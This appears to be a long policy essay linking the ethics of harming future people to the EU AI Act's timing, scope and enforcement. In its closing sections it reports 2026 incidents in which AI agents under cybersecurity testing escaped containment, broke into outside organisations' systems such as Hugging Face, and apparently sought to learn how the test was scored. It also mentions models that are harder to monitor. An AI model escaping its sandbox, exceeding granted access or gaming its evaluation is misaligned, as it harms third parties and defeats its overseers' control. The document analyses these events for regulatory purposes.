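The problem also takes time to develop. Children already born in 2030 can make the ordinary complaint that the decision made their lives worse. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by an ordinary act also owes their existence to it. A technology that changes where a whole country works would presumably have this effect much sooner.

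### Harm without a comparison

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman thinks that an action that brings someone into existence harms them if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not otherwise have existed. On this view, a company harms people if its product causes them to be born with damaged lungs in 2080, whoever they turn out to be.

But every life includes some pain, so Harman has to explain why having children is usually permissible. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, tests her answer with the case of Hiroko, who has an infection. If Hiroko conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be sighted. Mogensen assumes for the example that blindness lowers welfare, and many people then think Hiroko ought to wait. But if waiting meant never having a child, few would say she must remain childless,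 although conceiving now would do the same harm. Harman replies that in the first case Hiroko has an alternative that offers similar benefits without the harm.

Mogensen answers that people don't always have to choose such an alternative. A doctor who can save only one of two patients doesn't have to choose the one who will recover without pain. This example isn't decisive, because both patients exist and each has a claim to be saved, whereas an unconceived child has no claim to be conceived.

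With AI, the kind of alternative Harman requires often exists. The government in Mara's case could probably have had most of the benefits while keeping the systems correctable. The bigger difficulty is that Mara isn't in pain or injured. Harman's list gives sufficient conditions for harm, so it could be extended, but someone would have to argue for adding powerlessness to it. A regulator relying on this account could easily justify rules against causing disease and suffering, but would struggle to justify rules against a loss of control that leaves people comfortable.

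### Rights of people who don't exist yet

An act can violate someone's rights without making her worse off. If a hospital refuses to hire a nurse because of her religion and goes bankrupt a month later, she is better off for not having taken the job, but the hospital still wronged her. Mara might likewise have a right to a say in how her country is run, even though she would not exist without the decision that took that say away.

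On one version of this reply, people acquire rights only when they come into existence. The person who buries the drum breaches a duty today but violates someone's right only in 120 years. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, objects that this makes the wrong depend on luck, because the people who caused the damage will have wronged nobody if a later generation repairs it in time. The objection matters less to a regulator than to a philosopher, since a duty that exists today is enough to justify banning the burial.

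Floris argues that people in the distant future have rights now, as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He compares them to the dead. People can respect a dead woman's wishes because they were hers, even though she no longer exists, so he concludes that someone can matter without existing now.

He doesn't claim to solve the non-identity problem fully, but he adopts the philosopher Rahul Kumar's reply that what people owe someone can depend on what kind of being she is and not on which individual she is. A landlord, for example, has a duty to fix a gas leak for the next tenant, whoever that turns out to be. This explains how a duty can exist before anyone knows who will benefit. Whether it answers Mara's case is less clear, because the landlord's neglect doesn't bring the tenant into existence.

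#### Why Floris gives future people weaker rights

Floris also argues that the present rights of distant future people are less stringent than those of people alive now. In his view, being an expected person matters only because being an actual person matters, just as an opportunity to educate poor children matters only because educating them does. He concludes that actual persons have a higher moral status, though the inequality is temporary, since Mara will have the same status in 2080 as people have in 2030.

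Floris's view, which gives future people a lower status, may discount them twice. If someone has only a 50% chance of existing, the expected harm to her is already halved, and a lower status would reduce her claim again. The view would also give a weaker claim to someone virtually certain to exist in 2080, which is hard to reconcile with the thought that a slow poison is as bad as a fast one.

The practical effect is smaller than one might expect, because the strength of a right also depends on how much is at stake. In Floris's main example, a government can spend money either on preventing the worst effects of climate change for people living in two thousand years or on trivial benefits for people alive now, and the future people's rights prevail. If the same money would feed people who are hungry now, and the interests are equally weighty, the present people's rights prevail. He concludes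 that respecting the rights of distant future people should be a key moral priority, but rejects the stronger claim that effects on the far future matter most.

A regulator who accepted this could refuse to let banks and ministries give up control permanently just to save office costs. The choice would be much harder if the same systems would prevent famine now and there were no safer way to do it. Floris compares how weighty people's interests are, which doesn't settle what to do when a few people now have to bear a burden for the sake of billions later.

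### Better outcomes that nobody has a duty to bring about

Another reply is that the government in 2030 acted badly because it brought about a worse outcome, even if it wronged nobody. A population with an average of 80 is better than an equally large population with an average of 50, whoever belongs to each. This reply avoids the non-identity problem, but it gives up the idea that the government owed anything to Mara.

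A duty not to harm becomes harder to apply when a decision changes how many people exist. If total well-being is what matters, a million people with a well-being of 80 each have a total of 80 million, while a hundred million people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of 100 million. The larger population would then be better, although its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this type of result the "repugnant conclusion".

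Even where one outcome is clearly better, people may not be obliged to choose it. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill have argued that when enough value is at stake, moral constraints and personal freedoms become insignificant by comparison, so people ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen rejects this with the example of Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for an hour. Many people think it is right to rescue him however many viewers there are, although the enjoyment of enough viewers could plausibly add up to more value. If both are correct, large stakes alone don't create an obligation.

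Mogensen then argues that Hiroko might not be obliged to wait, although waiting would be better. She is permitted to have a blind child rather than none, and to have no child rather than a sighted one, so anyone who thinks she must have a sighted child rather than a blind one has to explain why. If she is permitted to conceive now, she is presumably permitted to do so each time she faces the same choice, and with enough repetitions the total loss of value could be arbitrarily large.

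Mogensen explains this by distinguishing reasons that justify an act from reasons that require it. A woman may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a stranger at great risk to herself. She may also stay at home playing video games instead of taking that risk, but she may not break her promise just to play video games. The chance to save a life can justify breaking the promise without requiring her to make the attempt. Mogensen suggests that the prospect of a happy life similarly justifies creating that life, and even making sacrifices to do so, without requiring anyone to create it.

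In an extended version of the view, people can have a duty not to create a life that wouldn't be worth living. A regulator could therefore be obliged to prevent a future full of misery, but not to make the future happier by changing who lives in it.

This conclusion is less convincing for loss of control than for ordinary progress. Mogensen notes that people feel most strongly that Hiroko should wait when her child would otherwise fall below some standard of normality. He distrusts that feeling and expects most improvements to the far future to benefit people who would be above any such standard. But a population without political power would fall well below what people in a democracy regard as normal, so someone who trusts that feeling can say the government was obliged to refuse.

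### The Paralysis Argument

If a duty not to harm does cover future people, it may demand far too much. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that, combined with some facts about ordinary life, the constraint against doing harm implies that people should do almost nothing. They regard this conclusion as absurd and offer it as a reason to question the usual form of the constraint. The argument has four steps:

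1. Almost everything people do has vast effects that they can't foresee.
2. Some of these effects will be harms and others will be benefits, with no reason to expect more of one than the other.
3. The reason against doing harm is stronger than both the reason against allowing an equal harm and the reason to provide an equal benefit.
4. So people should do as little as possible, because the harms that follow will then mostly be ones they allow.

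Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, and if one of them conceives a child that evening, it may be a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. That child will affect other people, who will then have different children too. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so every hundred additional motorists will have roughly one fatal accident between them. The drive also prevents fatal accidents, because the people who would have had them are never born, but on this view that doesn't offset the deaths it causes.

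Suppose a death one causes counts as −2, a death one merely allows as −1, and each life saved as +1. If the drive leads to 500 distant deaths and 500 distant rescues, it scores −1,000 + 500 = −500. If the same numbers follow from staying at home, the deaths are merely allowed, so the score is −500 + 500 = 0. Buying milk can't make up the difference, and even rescuing a hundred people on the way would only raise the drive's score to −400.

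MacAskill and Mogensen argue that no fixed probability threshold can mark off the effects that people may ignore as unforeseeable, since a chance small enough to ignore for one death may not be small enough for a million. Other people's choices need not break the link between the driver and the deaths. An arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator, for example, is involved in the killings even though others commit them. The non-identity problem doesn't remove the harms either, because for centuries many of the victims would have existed anyway.

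They are less sure that sitting still always counts as allowing harm. If an earthquake throws a man on top of a woman and he stays there until she suffocates, he seems to have killed her. But they think such cases are unusual, and that if the argument doesn't require people to sit still, it probably requires something almost as unattractive.

The argument would make risk tiers pointless for a regulator who appeals only to negative duties. A spam filter changes people's days just as a drive does, so the unforeseeable deaths it causes would outweigh any foreseeable difference between it and a model that helps people make pathogens. Passing a law would also have unforeseeable effects, so the regulator would have a reason not to act.

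#### The way out through beneficence

MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to try to benefit the distant future. Someone working to prevent an engineered pandemic hopes for benefits on the same scale as the unforeseeable harms. In the scoring example, a project expected to save 1,000 lives over the coming centuries would score 1,000 minus 500 for its side effects, or +500, so it would be permissible, unlike the drive.

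This permits only acts that serve the long-run future, so a person would have to devote their whole life to it. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that this is extraordinarily demanding. They point out that consequentialism is equally demanding, so believers in constraints could no longer object to it on that ground. A regulator would have to justify each rule by its effect on humanity's distant prospects, which would be difficult for a rule against unfair hiring tools. The regulator would also be relying on a very demanding positive duty.

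#### Unruh's defence of the constraint

Charlotte Unruh thinks people can keep the constraint against doing harm without accepting such a demanding morality. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), she argues that when, judged beforehand, an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Her doctoral thesis contains an earlier version of the argument.

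In the thesis *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) first rejects two easier replies. The first is that the duty covers only harms that are direct or reasonably foreseeable. She accepts this limit but argues that people can foresee that their acts will lead to some harms, even if they can't foresee which ones. Someone who knows only that a chemical will one day become poisonous still has a reason not to tip it into a well. The second reply is that people must be free to impose small risks, since they could hardly use their own bodies and belongings otherwise. She agrees but argues that the distant harms are almost certain to happen to somebody, so the risk isn't small.

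Unruh's own reply starts with a rock on the railing of a motorway bridge. Someone who puts a rock there endangers the drivers below. Someone who replaces a rock already there with an identical one, just as likely to fall but probably at a different moment, may change who gets hit but doesn't increase any driver's risk. Unruh argues that driving to the supermarket is like replacing the rock. For any person living 200 years from now, the drive is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. If a distant death therefore counts as −1 whether one causes it or allows it, driving and staying at home both score 0, and wanting milk can be reason enough to drive.

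MacAskill and Mogensen had already rejected a similar reply because of a case in which an ambulance's on-board AI makes it run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients inside. Everyone in town might be safer overall with this ambulance, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh answers that the constraint applies to each type of harm separately. The ambulance increases people's risk of being run over, and their better chance of reaching hospital doesn't offset that increase.

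The same reasoning makes it harder for an AI developer to defend a new danger by saying that its model will reduce others. A model that cures diseases but might escape human control increases one type of risk while reducing another. The benefits may still justify the added risk, but they don't remove the constraint. Whether a model increases one type of risk or only changes its causes depends on how finely one divides harms into types, since "dying in a pandemic" could cover deaths from both a natural outbreak and one that a model helped to start.

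If a developer argues that a rival would have imposed the same risk, Unruh's view supports that argument only if the developer really replaces the rival, as one rock replaces the other.

Unruh's way out of paralysis is much more useful to a regulator than the other one. Nobody has reason to think that a spam filter will cause more deaths in 2230 than it prevents, so its unforeseeable effects don't count against it. But if tests show that a model helps novices make pathogens, there is reason to expect more deaths with it than without it. The regulator can therefore treat the two differently without claiming to know the distant future.

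Her reply must still explain how an act can increase a risk to later people when it also changes which people will exist. Her thesis offers an explanation, because it counts ill-being as a harmed condition without comparing it to any other condition, and counts causing ill-being as harming. Like Harman's account, this works better for later people who suffer than for those who are comfortable but powerless.

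### Applying the duty to the three long-run risks

The mass death of people now alive is the simplest case, because the non-identity problem arises only for future people. A regulator can require strict precautions against an engineered pandemic without a theory about future people.

A lasting loss of human control would take something from people now alive, who can complain in the ordinary way. For those born later, the most promising argument is that they have rights. Floris thinks it plausible that distant future people have a right to the social conditions they need for self-respect, including just institutions, and a society that nobody can correct would probably violate that right. If a slave-owner brings two slaves together and they have a daughter, she owes her existence to slavery, but keeping her as a slave still wrongs her. Her case is easier than Mara's because the slave-owner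 could free her. If nobody in 2080 can give Mara's country back its power to decide, Mara's complaint has to be against the people who gave that power away.

How many later generations this duty covers depends more on the evidence of harm than on how far away the harm is. The effects of a traffic delay soon become impossible to predict, but people can expect a lasting loss of control to continue. If a developer has good evidence that its system would cause such a loss, it has a reason not to release the system, for the sake of people in 2300 as well as people in 2080. If the evidence is equally strong in both directions, the duty adds little. The duty also covers only what the developer itself does. Only a positive duty could require paying for research on keeping AI correctable, or protecting later people from systems built in other countries.

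The loss of future generations who are never born is different, because people who never exist cannot be worse off. Floris distinguishes expected persons from people who could have existed but never will, so his argument does not clearly support a right to be created. If every couple freely decided not to have children, humanity would end without anyone violating a right of the unborn.

Many people nevertheless think that this loss would be enormous. MacAskill and Mogensen cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That figure depends on counting possible future happy lives as a good to be increased. Mogensen suggests that this good can justify sacrifices without requiring them. A legislature that accepted this could spend public money on preventing extinction,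 but would not breach a duty to the unborn if it didn't.

Suppose one pathogen would kill 7.9 billion people and leave 100 million to rebuild, while another would kill all 8 billion. For a regulator who counts only duties not to harm people now alive, the second is about 1% worse, because it kills 100 million more. Adding duties not to harm later people doesn't widen the gap, since only the first pathogen leaves any later people to harm. A regulator who wants much stricter limits on the second has to appeal to a positive duty to keep humanity going or to the value of the lives that would never begin.

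## Does the law act in time?

Critics make two distinct complaints about the AI Act's timing. They say the law is reactive, because the EU writes rules only after a new technology or harm has appeared, and that it is delayed, because the EU postpones rules it has already written.

### What prompted the later rules

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council were still working on the bill when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added the chapter during their negotiations. Defossez and Napier (2026), in *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, describe the result as a diluted compromise. On their account, France, Germany and Italy resisted the strong early proposals and wanted codes of conduct instead, because they feared for start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The legislators settled on light duties for most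 general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with systemic risk. Defossez and Napier see the high computing threshold as another concession to those fears.

Legislators therefore wrote the chapter in response to a technology, not a catastrophe. When they reached agreement in December 2023, no model had helped to start a pandemic or permanently escaped human control. For long-run risks, whether a rule comes before the harm matters much more than whether it comes before the technology.

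The ban on sexual imagery fits the complaint better. The Commission published its draft of the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*. The Brussels Times reports that Parliament and the Council added the ban during their negotiations. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) state that people had begun to use systems that generate such imagery widely since the EU adopted the Act, and that the spread of "nudification" apps had created an urgent need for a ban.

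The EU could have foreseen the use of AI to generate child sexual abuse material. Defossez and Napier cite a Canadian man who received an eight-year sentence in 2023 in a case involving such material. A year later, the EU adopted an Act that only required people to disclose deepfakes. The ban has since addressed their complaint that the Act was too weak here, but it is the kind of fix they expected the Act to keep needing.

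Once legislators took up the ban, they moved fairly quickly. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates its amendments to 26 March 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December, about eight months later. A bill amending the Act was already under way, which helped. The Council had wanted a date around February 2027. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that that date would leave "almost one year of harm". A late ban on these apps still protects everyone who would have been targeted afterwards, which would not be true of a rule passed after an engineered pandemic.

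### Fixed categories for systems that change

Defossez and Napier think the Act will keep needing such repairs ("constant reactive amendments") because it puts AI systems into fixed categories. They imagine a company that launches a customer-service chatbot as a minimal-risk system. Six months later, the chatbot has learned to flag "problematic" customers, gained access to sensitive data and begun deciding whom to serve first. They argue that it has almost certainly become high-risk, but that nothing in the Act reclassifies it automatically.

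The gap is real but smaller than the chatbot example suggests. Annex III doesn't list customer service, so the chatbot would probably become high-risk only if it started doing something listed there, such as judging who should get credit. If a company deliberately gave it that job, Article 25 would make the company responsible as its provider. The remaining gap consists mainly of systems that drift into a listed use without anyone deciding that they should.

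Their criticism also applies less well to general-purpose models. They argue that the Act would have classified GPT-3 as a text generator and missed the abilities that users discovered later, such as writing code. But the Act sorts general-purpose models by capability, and the Commission can move a model into the top tier after release. Defossez and Napier answer that the Commission will always be catching up, because small models keep getting more powerful and developers can design models to stay below the computing threshold.

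They consider three alternatives. The law could require systems to be monitored continuously and reclassified when their capabilities change, but a developer's duties might then change without warning. It could increase the duties gradually as capabilities grow, but officials would need to be able to audit systems in real time. It could also expire unless legislators renewed it, which would force them to reconsider it regularly but might create a backlog. The Code of Practice already contains something like the first two, since signatories must tie their safeguards to what a model can do. For high-risk systems, the EU has mostly chosen to keep developers' duties predictable.

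### From the proposal to the postponement

The table shows how long each part of the law has taken, with future dates as they stand after the Omnibus.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the Council agree on a text that covers general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
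| 2 February 2025 | The original bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on general-purpose models apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the agreed text, and the Council follows on 29 June |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models; original date for high-risk uses in Annex III |
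| 2 December 2026 | The bans on sexual imagery apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025; original date for high-risk products |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus took effect six days before the duties on hiring tools and other Annex III systems would have applied. If the new dates hold, hiring tools will first have to meet the high-risk requirements more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

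#### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The European Union explains in its recitals that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. It concluded that keeping the original date of August 2026 would have raised companies' costs too much. A standard might tell the maker of a hiring tool which statistical tests to run on its training data. According to Defossez and Napier, the standards bodies had pushed their work back from August 2025 to "well into 2026". The lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the delay inevitable because the original date was practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*.

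The EU applied other parts of the Act on time even though its guidance on them was late. The Commission published its guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The Code of Practice came out in July 2025, two months late and only weeks before the duties on general-purpose models applied.

The high-risk tier does depend on more preparation. Some products need an outside assessment, which their makers can't get if no approved body exists. But according to the Omnibus's recitals, outside assessment within Annex III currently applies only to biometric systems. A shortage of assessors is therefore a poor reason to postpone the duties on hiring tools, though a lack of standards and supervisors is a better one.

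The recitals may also leave out some of the politics. Defossez and Napier describe a Polish-led push in 2025 to pause the rules until standards were ready, and a warning from the US vice-president, JD Vance, that excessive regulation could kill the industry. They also attribute much of the Act's vagueness to haste in the original negotiations, which legislators wanted to finish before the 2024 European elections. If they are right, there is a trade-off between the two complaints about timing, because a legislature that acts early to avoid being reactive is more likely to pass a vague law that companies need guidance to follow.

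The EU could postpone the duties again, but it hasn't planned to. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards appear. By 20 November 2026, the Commission had still not adopted its final guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Its guidance on monitoring systems after their release is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start to apply. If this guidance is late too, Raposo's complaint that the EU moved deadlines without fixing the underlying problems will be harder to answer.

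### Systems already on the market

The postponement also has a permanent effect. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules take effect. The original Act set the cut-off date at 2 August 2026 (*Article 111, EU AI Act*). By moving the date, the Omnibus extended this exemption to systems that companies release during the postponement.

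Caroli gives the example of a hiring tool, which may stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if a company releases it before 2 December 2027 and does not substantially alter it. According to the recitals, the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. A company could therefore sell one copy of a system to a hospital on 1 December 2027 and then sell identical copies to a thousand other hospitals over the next decade. A competitor that launched a similar tool a week later would have to meet every requirement.

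This gives companies a reason to release products early. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the incentive would be greatest for the riskiest systems because they have the most obligations to avoid. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, predicted a race to market before the deadline. Both spoke in April 2026, before the new dates became law.

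The exemption could also discourage repairs. Suppose a company discovers in 2028 that its older tool ranks people with career breaks too low. Adjusting a setting might leave the exemption intact, but redesigning the tool could subject it to all the high-risk duties at once. The company may prefer the smaller fix even if it works less well.

Many systems will probably lose the exemption because AI products change often, and replacing the model inside a hiring tool would be hard to call insignificant. Legal 500 warns companies not to count on an early launch for this reason. The exemption would therefore last longest for tools that companies don't improve. It also doesn't apply to the bans in Article 5, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

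One purpose of an exemption like this is to avoid disruption, such as a hospital having to switch off its software overnight. But a long transition period would do that too. Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025, for example, got two years to comply, not a permanent exemption.

### Sixteen months at the pace of AI

The postponement lasts 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for products. One way to compare this with the pace of AI is to use the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months. If that rate continues, the growth over the postponement is

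growth = 2^(16 ÷ 4) = 2⁴ = 16.

If a model could do a one-day job at the start, later models could do a 16-day job by the end. For products, 12 months would mean three doublings, or eightfold growth.

These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. At those rates, task length would double between two and a half and five and a half times in the 16 months, growing somewhere between sixfold and 44-fold. METR also cautioned in May 2026 that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and at least one model had already reached that level. The measure therefore can't show whether the trend is continuing among the most capable models.

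AI's ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't make every use of it more dangerous. A program that ranks CVs doesn't become less fair because other models can work for 16 days without help. But the program itself may change during the postponement, for example by becoming an agent that finds, interviews and rejects candidates. The Act's general requirements on risk management and human oversight would apply to such an agent, but a technical standard written for software that ranks CVs might already be out of date.

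#### The duties that the EU did not postpone

The Omnibus did not postpone the rules on the most capable models, which makes the comparison less worrying. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 and has already begun inquiries. The 16-month postponement is therefore not evidence that the EU has delayed dealing with the risk of an engineered pandemic.

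The Omnibus also strengthened some enforcement. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company does not comply with certain orders. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day.

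However, the rules on general-purpose models also had delays. For their first year, or three doublings at a doubling time of four months, the Commission could not fine a company that ignored them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, less than a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Later revisions could also be slow. The Omnibus took about eight months, or two doublings, from proposal to entry into force, even though it was an urgent amendment to an existing law. The original Act took more than three years.

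The postponed duties also bear on long-run risks. Annex III includes critical infrastructure, migration and the administration of justice, and one duty is to design systems so that people can oversee them. If control passes to AI gradually, as one institution after another hands over its decisions, it would happen partly in these areas. A government that buys such a system before December 2027 may not have to make it comply with the high-risk rules until 2030.

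### Whether a duty not to harm can wait for a standard

On the negative-duty view, companies have a duty not to impose careless risks even before a committee finishes a technical standard. A defender of the delay can reply that people need to know what a law requires before the state punishes them for breaking it. Suppose a government requires motorists to have "adequate" brakes and promises to publish a test, but never does. It would be unfair to fine a driver whose brakes might or might not pass, but the government could still fairly fine a driver who has no brakes.

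Much of the high-risk tier resembles the borderline case. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a company can reasonably ask how accurate a hiring tool has to be. But the company doesn't need a standard to know that it should check whether the tool marks people down for career breaks, and correct any serious fault it finds. The need for clarity is a much better reason to postpone the detailed requirements than to postpone all of them.

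The EU could have applied the basic duties in August 2026 and delayed only the fines, much as it did for general-purpose models. This would have helped some victims. For example, someone injured by a faulty AI medical device in 2027 can't use a breach of the high-risk duties to support her claim under the Product Liability Directive, because those duties don't apply until August 2028. She can still rely on the separate rules for medical devices. Companies would object that unclear duties expose them to lawsuits as well as fines, but a court could take the missing standards into account when deciding whether a company had breached a duty.

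The exemption for older systems is harder to defend on grounds of clarity. Once the standards exist, the maker of a tool released in November 2027 can read them as easily as a competitor that launches in January 2028. Applicants also face the same risk from both tools. A supporter of balancing could defend the exemption if the cost of redesigning old systems outweighed the harm prevented, but someone who thinks the Act enforces a duty not to harm would have to call it a gap in enforcement.

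Waiting for standards would be most dangerous with long-run risks, because researchers have no settled test for whether a model could escape human control. Article 55 instead requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. This leaves providers less certain about what counts as compliance, but it lets the duty apply before there is a settled test.

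## Does the law reach the places where long-run risks arise?

Even a law that takes effect in time may not apply where a danger arises. Most duties in the AI Act begin when a company places a system or model on the EU market. Critics who call the Act too narrow worry about models that a company is still testing, uses only internally, builds for military use, sells only outside the EU or trains with less computing power than the Act's threshold. In the summer of 2026, two American companies provided a real case involving models still in testing.

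### The incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (26 August) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although the test should have kept them apart. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test awarded points, rather than to steal the answers.

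Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems without permission during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one internal model. The tests were meant to run in a simulation, but KultureGeek reports that a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner gave the models access to the real internet.

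In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also mentioned similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico. The targets included companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

None of this came close to causing mass death or a lasting loss of human control, but it matters for long-run risks because a more capable model could do far more damage in the same way before anyone offered it for sale.

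### The Commission's inquiry

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | EU officials confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic have briefed the Commission |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| Late August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | Virkkunen describes the requests in a speech in Dublin |
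| 6 November | The AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission receives the companies' replies |
| December or January | The Commission may open formal proceedings |

Sources disagree about some of these dates. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, which must be too late because Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported them on 26 August. Mätzler's date of 24 August fits better.

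Mondaq also separates two sets of Commission requests that news reports often merge. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data, so the Commission probably did not question 30 companies about rogue agents.

The order of events in the autumn is harder to reconstruct. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on 14 October that the Commission was investigating the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that report and adds that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dates the Commission's approach to October. But ECO's *Bruxelas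 volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the specific questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November, and that the earlier requests had been about general practice. KultureGeek counts two requests to each company. Most likely, then, the Commission sent a general request in August and a specific one in November, and the public learned in October who had received the first.

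The November questions covered how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December, or possibly January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. A regulation in force since 10 August, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets a company see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings before any fine.

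#### What the Commission did not know

In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She didn't say which cases. They were probably not the two best-known ones, because officials told reporters in July that both companies involved had informed the Commission before going public (Foo, 2026).

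Part of her explanation was that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to trace it to its own agents. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and that period would have started only then. If the attack counts as such a breach, OpenAI could have reported it on 25 July, two weeks after it began, and still met the deadline. Through a reporting duty, a regulator can learn only what the company knows. According to Bot Mutiny, members of the scientific panel feared that many incidents go unreported.

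The AI Office also has only about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks that is far too few. The office has other work too, and Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Euronews (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover threats to fundamental rights.

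### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The legal dispute is about Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before release. According to the recitals, the Act excludes them because it should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

The lawyer Barry Scannell of William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament also argue that the rules don't apply to testing, which they say leaves Europeans "unprotected". One of the four negotiated the text, which is awkward for the Commission, but a court would give more weight to the wording than to his recollection of it.

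The Commission rejects this view, but its representatives have described the law's reach differently. Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell'UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi* quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU can enforce it "starting from the testing phase" if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, and the incident did affect customers in the EU.

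#### The escape as the trigger

The official's rule is hard to find in the Act. The exclusion ends when a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and an escape is neither. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to attack Hugging Face. Article 2 also takes "testing in real world conditions" out of the exclusion, but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, run to gather data, so an accident probably doesn't count.

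The Commission compares an escaped model to a virus that gets out of a laboratory, which explains why a regulator should care. But laboratory safety rules apply before anything leaks, so that inspectors can find a broken seal in time. On the official's reading, the Act would apply to a company's containment only after it had failed. That may be acceptable for a hack whose victims can repair their systems, but it would offer little protection against a model that nobody could shut down.

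#### The failure to assess the risk

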